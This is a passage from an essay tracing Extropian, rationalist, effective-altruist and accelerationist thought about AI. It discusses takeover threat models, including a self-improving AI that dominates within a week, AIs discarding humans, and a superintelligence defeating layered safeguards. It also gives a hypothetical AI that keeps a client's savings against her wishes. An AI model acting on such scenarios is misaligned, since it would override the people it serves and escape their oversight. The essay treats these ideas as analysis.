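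The stricter reading had a practical reason behind it, since a political thread attracts people who want to argue about politics and can therefore change a forum even if the existing members behave perfectly. When LessWrong tried a politics thread in 2012, one commenter in *Personal is Political* opposed it because of "politically tinged fragmentation", then used the thread to recommend Mencius Moldbug, the blogger behind neoreaction. Members still had views about government under the norm, but they argued for them less often in public, so it is hard to tell from the archives how much Extropian libertarianism survived.

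### Two views of an intelligence explosion

Hanson's reply to the 2006 draft already contained most of his side of the later debate. He could not see how "a single relatively isolated AI system" would suddenly become overwhelmingly powerful. When knowledge accumulates in many small pieces, he wrote, growth happens in the largest system that can share them. Animals share genetic improvements within a species through sex, and people share ideas through language and trade. An AI would break away from everyone else only if it could share knowledge internally enormously more easily than with outsiders. Ideas already move much more easily within one person's head than between people, yet no individual invents more than the rest of the economy.

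This is close to Hayek's argument that useful knowledge is spread among many people. Yudkowsky's view is closer to Vinge's, in which a mind designs a better mind. Both ideas had circulated among the Extropians for years.

The two men argued the question at length on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, with a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala. "Foom" is the sound of an AI taking off. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that seeks investment for a plan to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements secret, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s set out to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. The team showed the public its first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing,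 but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson's case runs as follows:

1. Most innovation consists of small improvements from a large community. Engelbart had the important insights, but useful tools also need thousands of minor ones.
2. What a mind knows matters more than its basic design. New York has a poor layout, but few people would move to an empty city with a better one.
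3. Developers who share standards and trade improvements will progress faster than one who works alone.
4. AI will therefore improve across a whole industry. The leading firm may become fabulously rich, but it will still need suppliers and customers and will have rivals close behind.

Yudkowsky started from the history of brains instead of the history of economies:

1. Evolution, a crude process of trial and error, improved brains all the way to the human level without running into diminishing returns. Our brains are only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet we can do vastly more than chimpanzees.
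2. Writing and science improved what people know, but left the brain as it was. An AI that rewrites its own code improves the thing that does the improving.
3. Such a process will probably either fizzle out or explode, because steady progress at a pace humans can follow requires just the right rate of diminishing returns.
4. AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they have learned, so most gains would stay inside the system that made them.
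5. One system could therefore go from unnoticed to dominant, perhaps in less than a week, before anyone else could respond.

He thought Engelbart failed because his tools affected too little of the work. They made editing easier but couldn't improve the part of the brain that thinks of what to write. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better improves the team by 2.5%. If it accounts for half, the team improves by 25%, which may be enough to find the next improvement.

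Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to k more, the expected total from one initial improvement is 1 + k + k² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − k) when k is less than 1. This is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. At k = 1 the expected total has no limit.

Hanson replied that the economy is full of such loops. A larger population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport allows larger markets. Together these loops have usually produced steady exponential growth, and none has let one group take over the world. The chain reaction also leaves out time, since even an endless series of improvements can be slow if each takes longer to find than the last.

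They read the same precedents differently:

| Precedent | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| The first humans | People could save knowledge that had previously died with its owner | A small change in brain design produced an enormous jump in ability |
| Farming | Invading farmers made up only 20–50% of later populations in the places he cites, because locals copied them | Farming sets too low a standard for comparison with AI |
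| Industry | Britain led, but most of the gains went to Western Europe as a whole | Unmodified human brains still did all the research |

Hanson concluded that the advantage of going first has shrunk with each transition, as people have become better at copying and more dependent on one another. He preferred theories that economists had tested on many ordinary cases to a new one that applied mainly to a few extreme events. Yudkowsky answered that economists had tested those theories only on humans. He asked whether history would have kept to the same timetable if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest computer chips for fifty years.

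That is a good reason to doubt that economic models will hold for AI, but a much weaker reason to expect a takeover within a week. Yudkowsky argued that a week and a century are both arbitrary on the scale of a computer, which might perform 10¹⁵ steps in one and 10¹⁹ in the other, so an AI would be unlikely to need an amount of time between the two. But as long as an AI depends on people to build computers, run experiments and pay for electricity, human timescales are not arbitrary.

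### What each view implies for control

If Yudkowsky is right, nobody will be able to correct the first very powerful system, and its behavior will depend on the goals it started with. Its programmers would therefore need a design whose goals they could predict with near certainty before switching it on. Laws and rival companies would help little afterwards.

Hanson's view makes safety more like competition policy. He listed conditions that reduce the gap between the winner and everyone else, including leaks of information, shared standards, antitrust rules and firms that own stakes in one another. He advised people who fear a dominant AI to promote these conditions, and Yudkowsky accepted that they matter. But the two views have opposite implications for secrecy. Publishing research keeps rivals close together, which is reassuring on Hanson's premises but worrying on Yudkowsky's, because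 it helps careless developers catch up with careful ones.

In his best reply, Yudkowsky assumed for the sake of argument that Hanson was right about dispersal and no single AI would get ahead of the others. AIs as a group, he argued, could still leave humans behind, and they might all gain by getting rid of the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans". Hanson thought that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves and would not risk these by robbing us. Yudkowsky doubted that institutions designed around human honour and group loyalty would protect us from beings that had neither.

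Hanson is less convincing here than he is about the speed of takeoff. Property law in the United States survived the dispossession of Native Americans because settlers could respect one another's titles while ignoring those of people too weak to enforce them. AIs might likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours.

Hanson and Yudkowsky ended their debate without agreement, but both recommended cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes Hanson's postscript "We Agree: Get Froze". Cryonics had been popular among the Extropians.

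### The debate after the rise of large models

Neither man predicted how AI would develop. Hanson thought that software copies of human brains would probably come before hand-built AI, and he sympathised with Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky expected more from insights into the design of minds. Companies instead trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Yudkowsky has since conceded that deep learning became general much faster and earlier than the view he argued for in 2008 had suggested.

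Hanson has done better so far on dispersal. *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes his later observation that machine-learning systems are "relatively close to each other in their abilities" and improve gradually. In late 2026 several companies still sell models of broadly similar ability, and these companies depend on chips that other firms make. Knowledge has also been easier to move between AIs than Yudkowsky expected. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained a small model, Alpaca, on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written.

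Hanson's timing looks much worse. In 2019 he told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that it was too early to build a field of research on its risks. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. His claim that innovation comes in small steps could still be right, since small steps can follow one another quickly.

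The evidence bears less on recursion, which is central to Yudkowsky's argument. A commenter on *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* notes that self-improving AI was once a hypothetical subject on the list, but that there are now "at least technically qualifying examples". But Yudkowsky's prediction concerns an AI that can do most of the research without people, and steady progress before that point does not count against the prediction. In 2008 he described a path on which researchers with limited understanding use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this path less likely than a sudden takeoff, but it is close to what happened.

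His analysis did rule out one outcome, that AI would pass the level of a very clever human and keep improving smoothly. Current systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, so people will disagree about whether this prediction can be tested yet. If AIs come to do nearly all AI research and the leading companies remain close together, Hanson will have been right about the main point. A leader whose advantage grew with each round of self-improvement would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

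### Effective altruism arrives from Oxford

Effective altruism grew mainly out of concern about poverty rather than superintelligence, so *Extropia's Children Redux* (Evans 2023) claims too much when it traces the movement, along with rationalism, to the Extropians' list. Its philosophical starting point was Peter Singer's 1972 argument that failing to give to famine relief is like letting a child drown to save your clothes. GiveWell, in New York, began comparing charities in 2007. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities, at first mainly those that fight poverty.

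Ord later joined Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Bostrom's arguments about future lives started from the same kind of moral philosophy, so donors who already cared equally about strangers in other countries only had to extend that concern to future generations. Some transhumanists were reasoning this way before the movement had a name. A correspondent in *Superlative Summary*, a 2007 blog exchange about superintelligence, finds Bostrom's case convincing enough to "place less weight on near-term well-being than on the further future", and mentions the estimates used in "allocating my effort".

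Effective altruists added the habit of asking how much good a donation does. Suppose a malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, so that $1 million saves 200. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $1 million spent on AI safety does as much good if it reduces the risk of extinction by 200 in 8 billion, or one in 40 million. That seems a very low threshold, but nobody can measure whether a particular grant meets it, or even whether the grant increases the risk.

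Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell criticized the Singularity Institute in a long LessWrong post in 2012. He thought the institute had accomplished too little to deserve donations. He also suggested that people could build powerful AI as a tool that gives answers and leaves any action to them. The critique became the site's most popular post up to then, which is good evidence that the community had kept the Extropians' habit of frank dispute.

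Effective altruism also gave people a reason to care about the distant future that did not depend on the hope of living for centuries themselves, as it had for many Extropians. An effective altruist is supposed to weigh everyone's life equally, including the lives of people born long after the donor's death. This argument could appeal to philosophers and philanthropists who had no interest in cryonics.

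### The old circle in 2026

The older motive was prominent on 9 January 2026, when More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met online for the debate described at the start. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project organised the debate, and the announcement, *AI and Human Change*, complained that the public argument had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

More thinks the greater danger is failing to build advanced AI, because people would go on dying of old age. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) is an unsigned account, fuller than the others but less reliable. According to it, he also argued that only a global authoritarian regime could stop AI development, and that such a regime would be an existential threat. He saw no reason why many AIs with different training should all turn against people.

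Vita-More agrees with More that the case for doom is weak. On its page, her project accuses Yudkowsky of using metaphors that "collapse possibility into inevitability" and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. At the debate, she favoured a relationship in which people and machines both make concessions.

Mindplex presents the other speakers as a group that stresses the danger of not building AI. But its reporter belongs to what he calls the hardline pro-AI camp, and this probably makes Sandberg sound more confident than he is. Sandberg takes the risks seriously and hopes to manage them with several imperfect safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. If each of four safeguards misses one failure in ten and they fail independently, only one failure in 10,000 gets through all of them. Yudkowsky objects that a superintelligence would look for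 the places where the holes line up, so the safeguards would not fail independently.

Stellar Moments quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the four had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". That is only partly right. Suppose he and More agreed that building AI now carried a 10% risk of extinction, and that waiting would remove it. If only people now alive count, and AI would cure ageing, a delay of up to about 20 years is worthwhile. If future generations count too and could last a billion years, a delay of up to around 100 million years is worthwhile. So More's argument from ageing is much stronger for someone who cares mainly about people now alive.

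Yudkowsky doubts that merging with AI would make people safe, but according to the same account, he has some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many of them start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He imagined a hundred uploaded and "extremely paranoid" people who would alter one member of the group at a time and watch what happened. His view here is close to the preference More expressed in 1999.

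## Acceleration: from British cyber-theory to e/acc

Yudkowsky told the Extropians in 1999 that he was trying to accelerate AI, about a decade before "accelerationist" came into use as a label. Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* recounts that the British theorist Benjamin Noys applied it in a 2010 book to philosophers he opposed, who thought the way out of capitalism was to intensify it and speed it up. Noys took the word from Roger Zelazny's novel *Lord of Light*, in which the rulers of a distant planet pose as gods and hoard advanced technology, which the Accelerationists want to share.

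Several groups have since adopted the word, and they have little in common except that they want something to speed up. Nick Land, the philosopher Noys mainly had in mind, describes capitalism as a process that drives itself and will eventually do without people. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wrote a left-wing manifesto that proposed repurposing the technology capitalism had built "towards common ends". Lyddon, in *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, dates the end of this left-wing version to Donald Trump's first election win in 2016 and the death in 2017 of the critic Mark Fisher, the movement's best-known sympathiser.

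For the violent far right, accelerating means hastening social collapse through attacks that set people against one another. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) compares this to Italy in the 1970s, where far-right groups hoped that terrorism would make people want an authoritarian government. These attackers have no particular interest in AI, unlike effective accelerationists. Effective accelerationism began in 2022 and soon had variants, such as a "defensive" one that would speed up protective technologies first.

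Until then, there were only a few dozen accelerationists in the world at any one time, according to a *Guardian* history excerpted in afterxnature's *Iain Grant, Ray Brassier, and Robin Mackay reflect on accelerationism* (2017).

### Land's argument

In the 1990s Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick and led its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which the theorist Sadie Plant had set up. The unit had no real official status, and *Accelerationism, AI and Dark MAGA* (Evans, 2025) describes it as a piece of paper on a door. Its members combined French philosophy with science fiction and rave music, and took a great deal of amphetamine. In his 1994 talk "Meltdown", Land described markets that "learn to manufacture intelligence" and said that nothing human would make it out of the near future. He had a breakdown, left the university in 1998 and later moved to Shanghai.

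Land's prose is difficult, but Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, gives an argument that is fairly easy to restate:

1. A thermostat corrects any departure from the temperature it is set to. This is negative feedback, and it keeps a system where it is.
2. In positive feedback, a change produces more of the same change. Trade pays for industry, and industry makes more goods to trade. Land thinks that capitalism simply is this loop.
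3. The loop has no purpose beyond its own growth. People have carried it so far, but "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master".
4. Political decisions take time, and the faster the loop runs, the less time there is. Governments therefore lose control of it.
5. Whatever keeps speeding up social and technological change is capital by definition, so a left-wing accelerationism is impossible.

The fourth step is the strongest. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law about some technology. By the time the law takes effect, the technology will be 2.8 times as powerful if its power doubles every two years, and 64 times as powerful if it doubles every six months. But this is a problem mainly for laws that must describe the technology in detail. A government that controls something the loop depends on, such as electricity or advanced chips, can slow the loop down without understanding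 the latest product.

The fifth step is true only because Land defines capital so broadly that it includes Soviet rockets and the Pentagon's early spending on the Internet. The claim therefore implies nothing about private markets. Fisher, who had belonged to the Warwick unit, made the more interesting objection that capitalism also prevents change, for instance when a few companies come to control most of the Internet. Lyddon finds this persuasive. Land blames such stagnation on bureaucracy and progressive politics, which protects his theory from this objection but makes it hard to test.

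Land and the Extropians both admired markets, but for nearly opposite reasons. Hayek's tin market works by negative feedback, adjusting to what people want and can get. Land is interested in the market as a runaway process, and he does not expect human wants to matter in the end.

Land also doesn't think anyone can steer the process. "You can't command the process, but you can move with it," he told Sobchak in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* (October 2025). This is closer to a forecast than a programme. Someone who believes the forecast may decide to cooperate, but isn't obliged to.

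### Neoreaction and the rationalists

Land's politics became much more definite in 2012, when his online essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave a philosophical account of neoreaction, the movement around the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. The essay begins with libertarians who had given up on elections, such as the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible".

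The essay's case against democracy comes partly from the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe. Hoppe argues that elected politicians hold power for only a few years and so have an incentive to spend the country's resources before a rival does, while a king who expects to leave the country to his children has some reason to look after it. Land adds that libertarians will always lose elections because voters reward politicians who give them things. He concludes that libertarians should prefer "exit", the freedom to leave for a better-run place, to "voice", the attempt to persuade their fellow citizens.

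Moldbug started out as a libertarian of the Austrian school, the tradition of Hayek and Ludwig von Mises. He came to think that nobody could abolish sovereign power or bind it with a constitution, so he proposed to formalise it. In his "neocameralism", a state is a company that owns a country. Each share carries one vote, the shareholders elect a board, and the board hires managers. Residents are customers, who may leave but not vote. He names Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong as the nearest modern examples.

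Tom W. Bell had left open what would stop the strongest protection firm from becoming a state. Moldbug in effect answers that nothing would, so its owners should at least have a reason to run it well. In his scheme, the competition that the Extropians wanted between courts takes place between countries.

But a company that owns the whole country can also stop residents from leaving. It would least like to lose the most productive ones, and without a vote or an independent court they could do little about it. The proposal looks even worse if machines take over most of the work, because a threat to leave protects residents only while the owners need them. Land himself expects capital to stop depending on people.

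Land, Moldbug and Yudkowsky had readers in common, and a LessWrong commenter was recommending Moldbug by 2012. The three are the main characters of *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book by the critic Sandifer, according to Eruditorum Press. Lyddon writes that Land "fused" his accelerationism with Moldbug's ideas and the rationalism of LessWrong, but "fused" is too strong for Land's relationship with Yudkowsky, because they disagreed on the main question about AI.

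In a 2013 blog post, "Against Orthogonality", Land attacked the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. He argued that a mind devoted to becoming more intelligent would outcompete one that used its intelligence for another goal. The obvious reply is that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips could make more of them if it were more intelligent, so it might invest just as much in improving itself, and for just as long. Land's view resembles one that Yudkowsky had held in 1997 and later gave up. There is good evidence that Land read the rationalists, but it shows that he disagreed with them.

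### The physics of e/acc

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism" in an announcement he later admitted was partly a "shitpost". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* explains that the name was a jab at effective altruism. The founders thought fear of AI had made the technology industry timid, and they wanted people to build things. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published a longer statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer.

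The *Notes* are a list of points, and their authors describe them as "quickly put together". The main argument goes like this:

1. Matter that receives a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and dissipates it. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore makes futures exponentially more likely if matter in them captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy.
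3. Life, evolution and intelligence are successively faster ways of doing this. So are companies and states, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whichever of these use them best.
4. Central control interferes with this process of adaptation.
5. We should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

The second step goes well beyond the physics. The *Notes* trace it to results by Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In simplified form, Crooks showed that a process that produces entropy σ, in suitable units, is e^σ times as likely as the same process running backwards. If σ is 10, the ratio is about 22,000. This is why nobody sees smoke and ash turn back into a log. But the formula only compares a process with its own reverse, so it does not imply that a process with a σ of 20 is more likely than a different process with a σ of 10.

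Which of two processes happens also depends on how hard each is to start. At ordinary pressure graphite is more stable than diamond, but diamonds don't turn into graphite within a human lifetime, because strong bonds between the atoms would have to break first. England's own work has to account for such barriers, which only under some conditions favour structures that absorb a lot of energy.

Even if the universe did favour whatever dissipates the most energy, it wouldn't be favouring intelligence. A burning candle gives off about 80 watts, roughly as much as a person at rest, and the Sun, which isn't intelligent, radiates some 20 trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses. The *Notes* get from heat to civilisation partly by changing what free energy is turned into. Early on, life turns it into entropy, but by the end civilisation turns it into "utility", which depends on what somebody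 wants and isn't part of thermodynamics.

The fourth step doesn't need the physics. Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators rely on crude models of society, that information loses detail on its way up a hierarchy, and that a centralised system fails badly if the people at the top are corrupt. Most of this is close to Hayek, and it is the best part of the *Notes*. The argument should also worry anyone who expects one company or one AI to run much of the economy.

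Beff Jezos and bayeslord cite in support Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness in a population rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half of an economy is growing at 0% a year and half at 10%. The average is 5%, and it rises by about a quarter of a percentage point a year as the faster half becomes a larger share. If the halves grow at −10% and 20% instead, the average is still 5%, but tripling the spread makes it rise about nine times as fast, by more than two points a year.

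That is an advantage of letting people experiment. But the theorem assumes that the failures shrink while everybody else carries on. It does not apply to an experiment that could kill the whole population, which is the kind the AI safety movement fears.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if all the physics were right, the *Notes* would still need to give a reason why people should want what the universe tends to produce. A reader made this point in a comment below the text, using the example of a doctor who refuses to treat your mother's cancer because it is the will of the universe for her nutrients to return to the soil. You would find another doctor even if the biology were accurate.

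It is also unclear why people would need to work toward the future e/acc predicts. If thermodynamics guarantees that future, their effort makes no difference. If it doesn't, several futures are possible, and people need some other reason to choose among them.

Jezos and bayeslord could draw a better reply from their own text by making the duty conditional on wanting life and intelligence to last. Anyone who wants that should want them to spread, because most free energy lies beyond the Earth and a civilisation that tries to stand still will eventually fail. The argument is respectable, but its starting value doesn't come from physics. It also supports expansion more than it supports speed. Bostrom began with much the same hope of settling the stars and still put safety ahead of speed.

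Jezos and bayeslord also reply to two fears about machines that replace us. The first is that the machines might be "zombies", intelligent but without any experience. The *Notes* dismiss this because zombies would be at a thermodynamic disadvantage, but give no evidence for that claim. The second fear is that humanity itself would be lost. They answer that if every species among our ancestors had feared its offshoots, we would not exist. That is true, but we are glad of it because we are the offshoot. The argument gives a species in the Neanderthals' position no reason to welcome being replaced.

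The founders are less reckless than this suggests. The New Atlantis reports that both have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord calls "reliability engineering". They object to being guided mainly by fear. Not all sympathisers think the physics is complete, either. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* expects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's.

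### Andreessen's patron saints

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the web browser company Netscape and later of a large venture capital firm, brought these ideas to a much bigger audience. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) calls the market "a form of intelligence" and lists existential risk among the slogans of a campaign "against technology and against life". It also calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This is the old argument that slow drug approval causes deaths, applied to AI, but it leaves out any equivalent of the people harmed by bad drugs.

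In his manifesto, Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine", which he uses for the combination of technology and markets. He says that this machine works for us and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Land thinks that humans work for the machine, and only for the time being. The manifesto doesn't tell readers that it reverses Land's theory.

In place of notes, the manifesto ends with 56 "patron saints". About a third are economists. The names that matter for this history are these:

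| Group | On the list | Also named in the main text | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Earth network and its sources | Stewart Brand, Kevin Kelly, Louis Rossetto, Buckminster Fuller | Fuller | Norbert Wiener |
| Transhumanists | Ray Kurzweil | Kurzweil | Max More, Eric Drexler, Vernor Vinge |
| Austrian school | Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Israel Kirzner | Hayek | Murray Rothbard |
| Accelerationists | Nick Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord | Land | Srnicek and Williams |

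Douglas Engelbart is also among the 56, and Brand worked a camera at Engelbart's famous 1968 demonstration. So at least four of the 56 come from Brand's circle or its reading list. Andreessen was building Netscape when *Wired* was new, and he very probably read some of these people then.

We can't tell from the list what Andreessen learned from the people on it. Kelly is the clearest example, since the manifesto predicts an "intelligence takeoff" and Kelly wrote an essay explaining why he doesn't believe in one. The people Andreessen draws on in his argument are a better guide. He takes the knowledge problem from Hayek, the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil, and the idea of doing more and more with less and less from Fuller. He doesn't credit Brand, Kelly or Rossetto with any specific idea.

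More's absence proves nothing either, since people forget where they first met an idea. But a man willing to name 56 influences, including Andy Warhol and a character from an Ayn Rand novel, had no obvious reason to conceal an Extropian one.

Andreessen also borrows from a source unconnected to California, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti's Futurist manifesto of 1909. He calls it "a manifesto of a different time and place" and paraphrases its declaration that beauty exists only in struggle, replacing poetry with technology. Marinetti is also on the list, but the reworked passage is much stronger evidence of his influence than the name. Noys had already traced accelerationism back to the Italian Futurists in 2014.

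### Land's readers in San Francisco

In early 2026 about a hundred people went to a mansion in San Francisco to hear Land speak. It was his first public appearance in the United States since 2016. The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) describes the evening. David Holz, the founder of the image-generating company Midjourney, hosted it, and the founder of an AI-run hedge fund paid to fly Land in. Yarvin joined Land on stage. The two had never met and turned out to have little to say to each other.

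Afterwards a group gathered around Land at a fire pit. Many said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney. The reporter was struck by how unsure they were about what they were building, and did not find their questions especially right-wing. They asked what the point of politics or having children was if humanity was doomed. The musician Grimes asked whether people could direct AI towards human ends, and said she felt an urge to make it stop. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

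This is good evidence that some people at the leading companies find Land interesting, and people in the industry also told the magazine that more reading groups were taking him up. But it is poor evidence that he has influenced what the companies do. They employ thousands of people, and those who came were self-selected. Land was also in fashion by then, and the art magazine Spike had noted a run of long articles about him, including one in the *Financial Times*. An engineer may go to hear a famous prophet of doom out of curiosity or worry.

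Land is an odd hero for optimists because he believes, as Yudkowsky does, that superintelligence built along present lines will probably end humanity. They disagree about whether anyone can or should stop it.

### A descendant of the Extropians?

Evans calls Land's accelerationism the "British cousin" of Extropianism, with the same worship of markets and technology but a much darker mood. Their most likely common source is cybernetics. Brand's readers found in it a picture of the world as one connected whole, Max More found support for free markets, and Land found a process with nothing to slow it down. This shared source would explain much of the resemblance even if Warwick and Los Angeles had no contact.

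With e/acc the likeness is closer, and people noticed it at once. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, welcomed Andreessen's manifesto as "extropian enthusiasm". On several points, though, the *Notes* are nearer to Land:

| | Extropians | Land | The *Notes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Decay, which living beings should resist | Disorder, which only a superhuman intelligence can escape | Something life produces, and the faster the "more optimal" |
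| Markets | A way for people to cooperate freely | A process that uses people | A form of intelligence that ought to grow |
| Optimism | An attitude people choose because it helps them act | Irrelevant | "Faith" in the process of adaptation |
| Human beings | Should improve themselves and live indefinitely | A temporary host | No more important than minds made of something else |

The difference over entropy is one of values. Living things maintain their own order by creating more disorder around them, much as a refrigerator keeps food cold by warming the kitchen. The Extropians valued that order, whereas the *Notes*, read literally, measure success by the disorder created. However, Verdon's wish to carry "the light of consciousness" to the stars suggests that he values the order too.

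More had expressly distinguished his principle of optimism from faith that good things will come, so the optimism in the *Notes* does not fit his principle. Andreessen comes closer to More's view when he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks we have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open.

The largest difference concerns the place of humans. In the *Notes*, Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", in contrast to transhumanism, which they find too centred on humans. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, nevertheless describes e/acc as a movement of "rationalists and transhumanists". Some Extropians would have agreed with the *Notes*, and Yudkowsky might well have in 1999. Max More, who wanted to become posthuman himself rather than be replaced, would have disagreed.

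The *Notes* do not credit any Extropian either. They cite England and Fisher, and a footnote credits Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Even so, e/acc's supporters tend to keep their distance from Land, as Ali Breland reported in *Mother Jones*. Some of Land's older readers distance themselves from e/acc in turn. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) dismisses it as "a centrist accelerationism" and quotes the investor Garry Tan, who had protested that he was a moderate Democrat and that technological optimism was "at the core of e/acc".

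The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, is limited evidence of Extropian influence, because Verdon could have picked up the word "extropy" from Land. Lyddon shows that Land also used it, to mean whatever makes a thing work.

E/acc's claim to stand above left and right also has transhumanist precedents. In an informal Twitter poll, e/acc's followers divided about evenly between the two, and Jezos said the real choice was now between acceleration and "degrowth". According to *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, the futurist FM-2030 accused both left and right in 1973 of accepting the human predicament and called his own side "Up-Wingers". But many new movements say the old parties are obsolete, so the similarity is weak evidence of a connection.

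The published evidence suggests that e/acc developed separately from Extropianism. Its founders took a theory of capitalism from Land and a vocabulary from physics, and they were reacting against effective altruism. Andreessen's manifesto is more like a revival of Extropianism, but he had read the same economists and futurists as the Extropians and may never have read *Extropy*. The best personal link is Perry Metzger, who started the Extropians' list and now chairs an organisation with Verdon on its board. That link comes too late to explain where e/acc's ideas came from, because the founders wrote the *Notes* before the organisation existed. A letter or an early chat log in which Verdon discussed More would change this judgment.

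## Autonomy: of persons, of markets and of machines

Suppose a woman lets an AI manage her savings. She has decided for herself what to do with her money, the market has no one directing it, and the AI trades without her approval for each transaction. People call each of these autonomy. Her autonomy conflicts with the AI's if she asks for her money back and the AI does not return it because it predicts that keeping it will earn more.

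A person is autonomous if she runs her life by her own judgement, and a market is autonomous if nobody decides what it should produce. A machine is autonomous in a weak sense if it can finish a job without further instructions, and in a strong sense if its makers can no longer correct it or switch it off. The AI safety movement fears that AI companies, which sell the weak kind of autonomy, will produce the strong kind by accident.

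The Extropians defended both personal freedom and free markets because they agreed with Hayek that markets help people carry out their own plans. Land kept the idea of a market that directs itself but abandoned the defense of personal freedom. Safety advocates want to limit what companies may build so that people keep control of their future. An accelerationist and a safety advocate can therefore both claim to defend autonomy, and both may be right because they mean different kinds of autonomy.

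The Extropians' combination works only while people can compete. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, admitted this in an October 2026 lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He warned that liberals may have to give up many of their basic principles if companies run by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

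When nobody directs a market, everyone involved can also disclaim responsibility for it. Rhodes (2026), in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, complains that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will set the pace. Both also say that competition with China leaves them no choice.

### Changing one's body, hiding one's messages and leaving

Brand's Catalog offered readers power over their own lives through tools, and the Extropians extended this idea to the body. In 1993 More used the phrase "morphological freedom" for the ability to alter one's body at will, through surgery, genetic engineering or uploading. Bell and Taillandier find that he considered every natural, moral or religious limit on self-transformation illegitimate, and that he called Extropianism a "micro-politics" of individual behaviour.

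Anders Sandberg gave a fuller argument in a 2001 talk. He argued that people have a right to live and to seek happiness in their own way, and that both require control of their own bodies. They therefore have a right to modify themselves and an equal right to refuse modification. On this view, a deaf person is as free to refuse an implant as another is to ask for one.

The argument is weaker when the change affects somebody who did not choose it. Bostrom thought the libertarian approach was less suitable for reproduction than for other matters, and he wanted the state to subsidise beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones. Building a superintelligence is more like having a child than like altering oneself, but its effects extend to everyone.

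The cypherpunks wanted a freedom that did not depend on a government's goodwill. Eric Hughes, Tim May and John Gilmore started the group in 1992 to spread strong encryption. Each extra binary digit in a key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless the cipher has a flaw, an ordinary person with a cheap computer can encrypt messages that even a powerful government cannot read without the key.

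The Extropian Hal Finney was also a cypherpunk and worked on PGP, the encryption program that Phil Zimmermann gave away in 1991. American officials investigated Zimmermann for three years because the law treated strong encryption as a munition, and they dropped the case in 1996. May admitted in his "Crypto Anarchist Manifesto" that criminals would use encryption and that people would use it to trade state secrets, but he thought it would spread anyway. His position is easier to defend for encryption than for AI, because a capable person still has to act on a secret message, whereas an AI may be able to do the work itself.

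Nozick offered a more general theory of how people with different values could live side by side. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha, and doubted that any one society could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people may found whatever communities they like, including strict or socialist ones, as long as members can leave.

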